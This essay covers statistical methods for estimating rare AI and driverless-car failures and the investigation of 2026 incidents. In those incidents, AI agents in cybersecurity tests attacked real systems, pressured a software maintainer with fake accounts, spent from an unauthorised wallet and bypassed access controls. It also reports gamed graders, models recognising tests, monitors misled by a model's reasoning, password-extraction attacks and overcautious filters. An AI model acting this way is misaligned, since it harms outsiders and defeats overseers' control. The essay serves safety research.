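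It won't need 11 billion miles if its cars are far more than 20% safer. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, the formula behind the last row of the table gives only about 180 million miles. But that formula relies on a normal (bell-curve) approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several such estimates, including RAND's, for using that approximation with very few crashes, and proposes a more exact method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes.

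If the cars are 80% safer than human drivers, an exact calculation shows that it would take about 580 million miles to demonstrate an improvement. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer deaths would be convincing evidence that the cars are safer. Cars that were 80% safer would meet that standard 87% of the time. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the beginning of 2028.

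Even then, the record would combine many versions of the software, and Koopman points out that each update can make past miles a poorer guide to future ones. The release behind the first school-bus violations ran on most of the fleet for about nine weeks. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive about 35 million miles in that time, and human drivers would cause an average of 0.4 deaths over that distance. No single release is likely to run long enough for anyone to measure its death rate.

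The blog Driverless Future argues that we can judge a self-driving car's safety without waiting for deaths. A car that is much better at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and minor crashes provide evidence much sooner. The argument works well for Waymo's cars, which had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. For their death rate to match the human one, their injury crashes would have to be more than five times as likely to kill someone as those of human drivers. The even larger reduction in serious-injury crashes makes that unlikely. But the argument works only for dangers that also cause minor crashes, and passing a stopped school bus may not be one of them.

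### Scores that look past the mean

Software agents are much easier to test repeatedly than cars, because a tester can give an agent the same task many times. One measure, often written pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of k attempts. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other one, while the second has a 90% chance on every task. Over five attempts, the first still scores 90%, but the second scores 0.9^5, or about 59%. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any task.

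Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* gives results for 18 models on routine business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first, completing 52% of the tasks on all five attempts. It reached only about 60% under the most generous scoring, which suggests that most of its shortfall came from tasks it seldom solved.

Another measure scores each question by the worst of k answers. If four answers to a medical question score 80, 80, 80 and 20, their mean is 65 and the worst-of-four score is 20. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, which 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the best models' average scores on it had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. A worst-of-k score can fall but not rise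 as k increases, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same k.

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, measure an agent's reliability in four dimensions, drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request
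- predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are

One part of consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability.

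The researchers measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy, with the result capped at 1. Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and succeeds at 80% of them scores 0.84. To score higher with the same success rate, it would have to be more confident about the tasks it solves than about the others.

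Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers ran each task five times, and also with reworded instructions, simulated technical faults and altered data formats. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but some could still do worse when an instruction was reworded.

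Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows accuracy ranging from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate the contrast because a weak agent that fails consistently gets a high consistency score, so it can still get a fairly high reliability score. The best reliability score is 0.13 short of perfect, less than half the worst score's shortfall of 0.31. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. Consistency has improved least, with the least accurate agent scoring 0.72 and the most accurate 0.77.

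In late November 2026 the tracker still covered only these 15 models. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, neither of which was more reliable than its predecessor on the general tasks. The final version of the study corrected an error in the consistency formula, which had given a score of zero to every task on which an agent's runs disagreed, even if four out of five succeeded. It also corrected a second problem, which was that some agents had been able to find the answers to the general tasks in a file left within their reach or on the web.

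The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, where averaging could hide rare violations. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. For example, the tracker's second-ranked agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, yet its safety score is 0.97. Including that score in the average would have raised its overall score from 0.86 to 0.89.

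Running 26 customer-service tasks five times each gives 130 runs, which is too few to detect rare violations reliably. If none of the runs contained a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. The limit would be higher for new tasks, because the runs repeat the same 26.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test by measuring how likely a question is to get a dangerous answer. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one later. A tester who records only "safe" treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous answer the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance. The measured probabilities show how close the model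 came to failing on each question.

The method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the questions (queries) that the model will face in use.
2. Estimate for each query the probability p that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, either by generating many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly.
3. Convert each probability to a risk score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
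4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment with 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The unusual scale in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted on this scale.

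Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance, and the eight between them lie on a straight line on the risk-score scale. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 queries to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, which divides it by 1.5. If the line continues, each further tenfold step divides the exponent by 1.5 again. It falls to 2.67 at 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 1 in 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60 of producing the behaviour.

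| Number of queries | Chance of the unwanted behaviour on the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

If the model answers each of 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one failure is roughly one in ten, because many slightly less risky queries add to the total risk. An ordinary test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would find no failures more than 99% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The forecast is far more precise because it uses near misses, but also because it assumes the line continues.

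Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information from four models. They measured 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances, so they could compare forecasts from small samples with results in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the predicted probability for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

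Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

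The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, depending on its instructions. Their forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

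### Why the forecasts can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real chatbot conversations. They defined risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, the largest with more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for every model.

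In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 2,050 others would be. The forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to show a large error, but it is still a reason not to rely on such forecasts for deployments thousands of times larger than the test.

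Some error is inevitable, because the highest scores in a small sample depend on luck. With ten scores, that luck makes the forecast too high more often than too low. Forecasts can also be too low because the true scores rise faster than a straight line as queries become rarer, as they do in a heavy-tailed distribution, or because the deployment contains a rare, much riskier kind of query that the sample lacks.

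Schwarzer and Niekum designed a password game that includes the second problem. A model is instructed never to reveal a secret password, and users try to extract it. Most prompts are moderately difficult, but three in each set of 935 end in text that an algorithm generated to break the model. A random sample of 44 prompts misses all three about 87% of the time. When that happens, the sample's ten highest scores come only from ordinary prompts, and a better method of fitting the line to them would not reveal the other kind.

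This may help explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. They generated the queries for each substance from a single instruction, so those queries probably resembled one another more than prompts from real users do.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. After many splits, the model's risk scores should follow the line more closely, even on new tasks.

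A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore lets a score influence training only when that would lower the score.

In the password game, this training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became roughly eight times smaller. Training the model only to lower its risk scores cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

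The second test used a simple grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers also corrected both sets of forecasts for their average bias, when the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

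The researchers designed both settings so that the original forecast would fail. On the real toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error was a little over half as large as before. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The score in the password game covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. This is good evidence against a common form of evasion. By the rule of three, though, the model could still leak the password as often as about once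 in 2,700 replies.

### What every estimate takes for granted

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use. Passing ten thousand tests on easy questions puts no upper limit on the failure rate for hard ones, and miles driven in Phoenix are weak evidence about driving in a Boston snowstorm. Schwarzer and Niekum could train for a difference between tests and use only because they had samples from both. The assumption is especially fragile with attackers, because they will change their methods once they learn what a model refuses.

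Any estimate more precise than the rule of three also assumes that no unseen kind of input matters. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one use in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 uses will contain no such input about 90% of the time, yet a billion uses will produce about 10,000 failures. The rule of three allows for this, because a sample of 10,000 uses with no failures gives an upper limit of 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A forecast based on near misses would not account for these failures, because the system may not come close to failing on any input in the sample.

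Testers can deliberately search for inputs that cause rare failures. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to occur in use, and may miss others because testers searched among the wrong inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing the most severe failures may itself be dangerous. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations and tests of difficult scenarios for driverless cars. They expected uncertainty to remain until the cars were in public use, so they favoured pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

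Developers can keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest scoring real queries as they arrive and tracking the highest score so far, so the sample keeps growing. If a new kind of query scores far above the line, the developer may be able to investigate it before the model gives its first dangerous answer.

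## How exceptions should be investigated and used to improve a system

Even a single failure can lead investigators to a cause, and removing the cause may prevent many later failures. Correcting the one case is rarely enough. In order, investigators should:

1. detect the failure and any near misses like it
2. reproduce it
3. decide whether it is chance variation or a distinct fault
4. estimate how often its conditions arise
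5. test the suspected cause by changing one fact at a time
6. choose a remedy
7. test the remedy on similar cases and on everything that worked before
8. release it gradually
9. watch for the failure to recur and for the average to fall

Some of the most detailed public investigations of AI failures concern cybersecurity tests in which an AI agent must find hidden data on a practice network. In several tests in 2026, agents left the practice network and attacked real systems. Anthropic examined four such cases involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI investigated the causes in *Investigating alignment failures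 in AISI's incident* (2026). OpenAI has published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

### Finding failures and near misses

Developers often find failures late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's cases happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model paid for something on June 26 from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. AISI was quicker after its agents misbehaved between July 25 and 28. Its *Incident Report* reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. Investigators then found 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 test attempts, according to the technical report that Willison quotes.

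A search for failures can also miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. It had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then screened 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

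Finding all four again is reassuring, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Developers could measure a search more precisely by planting a few hundred known failures in the records and counting how many it finds.

Near misses are easy to overlook because nothing bad happens. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's full technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity tests and recorded how far each went towards attacking an outsider. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Both models score zero on a count of completed attacks, although many of GPT-5.5's runs were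 near misses.

Aviation learned the value of near misses from a crash that repeated one. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit the ridge on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, grew out of that crash. It has received about two million confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before publishing reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, unless the violation involves a crime or an accident. The reports can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because reporting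 is voluntary.

Accidents are investigated separately, and under international rules the only purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board runs these investigations. It is independent of the regulator, can demand evidence, and publishes a probable cause and recommendations.

AI incident databases have few of the records and powers needed for a thorough investigation. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies heavily on news stories. Its entries often lack the system's logs, the exact software version and the number of times the system did the same task safely. Its editors cannot demand records from a company or protect an engineer who reports a mistake. Outsiders also seldom hear of near misses.

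Companies have started to report such incidents voluntarily. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting them, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, and published its first cases under a new framework in September. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these incidents.

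Anthropic has gone a step further by letting METR, an independent evaluator, study its transcripts and interview its staff. But METR's access initially lasts eight weeks and Anthropic has to agree to any extension, whereas an air accident investigator does not need the airline's consent to continue.

### Chance variation or a distinct fault

Because a language model's responses to the same input vary, investigators need to replay a failure many times. If a medical AI recommends the wrong dose in 48 of 50 replays, something about that case causes the error. If it does so in only one, the error may be ordinary variation.

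Replays can also show that a good result was lucky. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, which suggested that it would respect such a boundary. When Anthropic replayed the model's next ten actions from that point many times, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

The distinction between chance and a specific fault goes back to the 1920s, when the physicist Walter Shewhart worked on quality control for the Bell telephone companies. Shewhart separated variation that is always present in a process from variation with a particular, identifiable cause. The statistician W. Edwards Deming later called their sources common causes and special causes. When an AI estimates doses, small differences between patients are a common cause of errors, while a software update that confuses two units of measurement is a special cause.

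Shewhart's control chart helps tell chance variation from the effect of a new cause. Suppose an AI system makes an average of 16 errors a week. If the errors are independent and individually rare, the standard deviation is the square root of 16, or 4. Shewhart set limits at three standard deviations from the mean, here 4 and 28. A week with 22 errors is no reason to look for a new cause, because chance alone produces 22 or more in about one week in 11. Chance produces more than 28 only about once in 450 weeks, so a count that high is worth investigating.

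Errors with common causes can still be unacceptable, but there is no particular fault behind each one, so reducing them requires changing the whole system, for example by training a better model. Deming guessed from experience that about 94% of problems in organisations came from the system and 6% from special causes.

To demonstrate what happens when people correct chance errors one by one, Deming used a funnel. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table. Marble t lands a random distance e(t) from the point directly below the funnel. These errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ². If nobody moves the funnel, σ² is also the variance of the marbles around the mark. But suppose the operator moves the funnel after every drop to cancel the last miss:

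1. The first marble misses the mark by e(1), so the operator moves the funnel to −e(1).
2. The second marble misses by e(2) − e(1). The operator moves the funnel by the opposite amount, which takes it from −e(1) to −e(2).
3. By the same reasoning, the funnel is always at −e(t−1) when marble t falls, so the marble misses by e(t) − e(t−1).

If each correction offsets the whole of the previous error, the next result is off by the difference between two independent errors. The variance of that difference is the sum of their variances, so the corrections double the variance from σ² to 2σ² and raise the standard deviation by 41%. A developer who adjusted an AI's dose estimates after every patient who needed slightly more or less than predicted would make the estimates worse in the same way.

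This result assumes that the funnel starts on target. If its aim is off by a distance b, leaving it alone produces a mean squared miss of σ² + b², compared with 2σ² for correcting for the full miss each time, so correction is better if b is larger than σ. In many cases it works better to move the funnel by only a tenth of each miss, which gradually removes a steady error and adds only about 5% to the variance.

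The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real change as chance. Anthropic did this while training Mythos 5. It trained one version with tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees also found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5, and now believes removing the tasks was a mistake.

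Control limits describe how much a process varies when nobody changes it. Anthropic had deliberately changed its process, so a difference within those limits did not show that the change was harmless. Suppose alignment scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, and a change truly makes the model one point worse. A comparison of one run of each version would miss the difference about nine times in ten. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 16 runs of each version, which would be extremely expensive. When a comparison is this weak, developers should give more weight to what they already know, which in this case was that Anthropic had removed training meant to prevent the behaviour that got worse.

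Control charts are also of little use for the rarest failures, because there are too few of them to give meaningful counts. Investigators have to rely instead on replays and the details of each case.

### Deciding which faults to repair first

How often a fault causes a failure depends on how often its conditions arise and how often the system fails when they do. Replays measure only the second. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. But every run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and how often an agent with similar powers meets such a situation in ordinary use is unknown. A 60% rate would mean six attempts per million tasks if the situation arose once in 100,000 tasks, but six per 100 million if it arose once in ten million.

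Developers can then rank faults by frequency times severity. The table does this for an invented medical AI.

| Fault | Failures per million uses | Harm per failure | Expected harm per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells a drug name, which pharmacists usually correct | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Omits an urgent referral | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Doubles doses in every copy after a change of units | 0.01 | 50,000 | 500 |

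The last fault ranks first, but its estimated frequency is based on a single event in 100 million uses, so the expected harm could be anywhere from 25 to about 2,400. The developer should therefore find out how often units change before spending much time refining the other estimates. A fault that ranks second may still be worth fixing first if the repair takes an hour. A fault that breaches a per-behaviour limit needs a response whatever its rank.

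Any such list omits faults that nobody has seen yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 40 of 200 failure reports are of kinds seen only once, the next failure has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind.

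The reason is that 40 of the 200 reports are each the only one of their kind. Any of those 40 would have been new if it had arrived last, so the next report has about a 20% chance of being a new kind. This estimate is uncertain. If another 15 kinds have appeared exactly twice, for example, a 95% interval runs from about 12% to 28%.

By this estimate, about a fifth of failures would remain even if a developer perfectly repaired every kind of failure in the 200 reports. The remaining failures could account for more than a fifth of the original harm if they are more severe than the repaired kinds. The method assumes that the reports are a random sample of failures, and the result depends on how investigators classify them. For example, if they counted a wrong dose of each drug as a separate kind of failure, they would find more kinds that appear only once.

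### Testing the suspected cause

A plausible explanation can be wrong. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic's first account of the attacks, suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September, after replaying the incidents with changes to what the models saw.

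In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The researchers went back to a point before the attack and added one piece of information at a time.

| Information added | Replays in which the model still acted against the real company's site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
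| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. With the notice on the site, most of the remaining actions were limited to reading information. A remedy that only helped the model recognise real companies would therefore probably have failed.

Mythos 5's incident is harder to explain. When researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its attack, the share of replays in which it acknowledged in its reasoning that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took the next step towards the attack in about 45% of replays, the same as without the signs. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output explicitly identified the system as a live host on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays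 it looked for a simulated alternative.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested the same suspected cause in AISI's incident. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to continue its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these added, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

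When Anthropic replayed that incident, the model stopped in 2% of cases, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the targets were real people, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). These results are strong evidence that a mistaken belief about the targets was not the main cause of the attack.

Investigators also should not simply accept a model's explanation. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each output from Anthropic's incident on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

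Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause if two facts are each enough to produce a failure. Suppose an AI misses a disease if the image is blurred or the patient is very young. If a case involves a blurred image of a young child, changing either fact alone would leave the failure in place, and an investigator might wrongly rule out both. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of changes after testing single ones. AISI's test with 16 edits was useful partly because it changed many facts together and still found no effect.

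### Choosing a remedy

A developer can remove the conditions for a failure, add a barrier that catches it, or change how the system behaves under those conditions. According to Cyber Daily, AISI concluded that faulty setup had left its tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Its testers had also not thought it necessary to tell the models to avoid deceiving people. The obvious remedies are therefore to check that tasks have solutions and to state clear limits.

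But an instruction's effect may fade as the model takes more turns. Anthropic added a reminder to Mythos 5's transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. This could also help explain why editing an earlier summary had so little effect in AISI's replays.

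Giving an agent a way to stop can work better, but it needs testing as much as any other repair. When Anthropic told its research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during its own incident, but a faulty setup prevented it. It tried seven more times and eventually broke into another organisation's system.

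Isolating agents from the internet is a stronger protection because it does not depend on their judgement. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside partners that test its models without the usual safeguards. Isolation is much less useful for an agent whose job requires internet access.

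A monitor can be another safeguard, but a fix that helps it in one case can make it worse in another. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model's reasoning contained an acknowledgment of the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning could catch both attacks, but it would produce more false alarms.

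### Training on failures

Developers can also use failures to train a model, most directly by adding examples like the failure, paired with the correct response. Anthropic did a version of this by altering ordinary tasks so that they had no legitimate solution and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It then ran models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and scored them from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they argued themselves into breaking limits. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more of these tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

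Another method repeatedly increases the training weight of whichever group currently has the largest average error. Suppose a medical AI is 96% accurate on 9,500 common cases and 60% accurate on 500 rare ones, and this training changes those figures to 94% and 80%. The model then makes 100 fewer errors on rare cases but 190 more on common ones. The change is worthwhile only if an error on a rare case does, on average, more than 1.9 times as much harm as an error on a common one.

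Even if developers know the groups, the method can fail with a large model that memorises its training examples. It makes almost no errors in training, so no group appears to need extra weight, but it may still fail on new patients from the rare group. Developers need to limit memorisation and choose between versions by testing them on cases they have not seen.

Any kind of training on failures can go wrong. The repair may be too narrow, as with the Waymo software update that did not stop its cars from passing school buses. A model may also learn to recognise the wording of a test case instead of the danger the case was meant to illustrate. Testing with new wording and in different settings can reveal this.

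The repair may also make the system worse in other situations. Claude Opus 5 generally behaved better than earlier models when Anthropic replayed the incidents. But Opus 5 never stopped in the situation where the research model had stopped in 5.5% of replays.

A third danger is excess caution. Anthropic had left the tasks about limits out of Mythos 5's training partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, though it no longer believes they were a major cause of the laziness. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters are a clearer example. They would have blocked all three incidents that it studied in depth, but they triggered soon after processing the instructions, before the agents had done anything wrong, so they would have blocked legitimate tests too.

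Finally, publicity can distort which failures developers hear about. Suppose an AI misses 900 diagnoses and makes 100 bizarre remarks to patients. If 1% of the missed diagnoses and half of the remarks become public, the developer will hear of 9 missed diagnoses and 50 remarks. Training on those reports would focus on the less common and probably less harmful problem. Developers could correct the proportions by weighting each report by the inverse of its chance of becoming public, but they rarely know those chances. Auditing a random sample of cases avoids this distortion for common failures, though it will miss most rare ones.

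### Testing and releasing the repair

Reproducing a failure makes it much easier to test a repair. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 ordinary uses but in 60% of replays. If the repair did nothing, five replays without a failure would happen only about 1% of the time. Getting similar confidence from ordinary use would take about 460,000 uses without a failure. Five replays without a failure show that the repair had some effect, but not that it removed the fault. It would take about 300 replays without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system now fails in less than 1% of replays.

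The repaired system must also still handle the cases it got right before. Software engineers check this with regression tests, which rerun old cases, including previously repaired failures, after every change. An update that corrects 60 old errors and introduces 40 new ones improves the total score, but the 40 new errors may share a cause or affect one group of patients. Developers should therefore examine them as carefully as the original failure.

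Different tests can show very different amounts of improvement. In AISI's simulated tests, the share of runs in which the model attempted to deliver malicious code fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, the share with any severely harmful action fell only from 82% to 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions and used testing software that tried to provoke them. Anthropic's figures may exaggerate the remaining danger, but a reader who saw only AISI's would think the problem was almost solved.

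The improvement may also partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of AISI's runs, but much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the change came from better alignment. A repair that works only in situations that look like tests would not protect anyone in ordinary use, so developers have to keep monitoring models after release.

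Releasing an update gradually limits the damage from any new fault. Suppose a system handles a million cases a day, and an update introduces a fault that affects one case in 10,000. Using the update for every case would cause about 100 failures on the first day. Using it for a random 1% would cause about one a day, and developers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. They could also compare average outcomes in that 1% with those in the other 99%.

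Waiting those three days would also allow about 59 preventable failures if the update repaired an old fault that caused 20 failures a day. An urgent repair may justify a faster release, especially if developers can quickly reverse it. Gradual release will also miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions, such as a change of units at the end of the year.

A fall in failures after an update may be due to chance. If a system normally makes 16 errors a week and developers update it after a week with 22, errors will probably fall by about a quarter the next week even if the update does nothing. Developers can avoid this mistake by comparing the results with those of a randomly chosen group that did not receive the update. If a fault used to occur once a month on average and the repair failed, there would be only about a 5% chance of three months without a recurrence, provided the conditions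 that trigger it arise as often as before.

### What the AI investigations could not explain

Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. Mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model justifies getting around a limit, appeared in about 2–3% of its training episodes. They did not become more common during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes involved flawed tasks with no solution, and Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of those tasks. The model was right that it was in a simulation in these episodes, but it may have learned to assume this whenever it was uncertain.

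Anthropic's experiment shows that additional training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the lack of this training caused the attack. The company has added impossible cybersecurity tasks to its pre-release tests, along with monitors that stop a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

AISI also strengthened its monitoring and isolation. Its explanation was that training had favoured completing tasks too strongly, but it lacked the information about training needed to test this. Tech Times UK reports that AISI also could not tell whether Mythos 5's biased reasoning led to the attack or only justified a plan the model was already following. If the reasoning only justifies the behaviour, training a model to reason more honestly might not change the behaviour.

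In OpenAI's cases, training itself may have rewarded misconduct. In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI that graded its work did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that graders like this may have rewarded cheating in earlier training and so contributed to another incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results.

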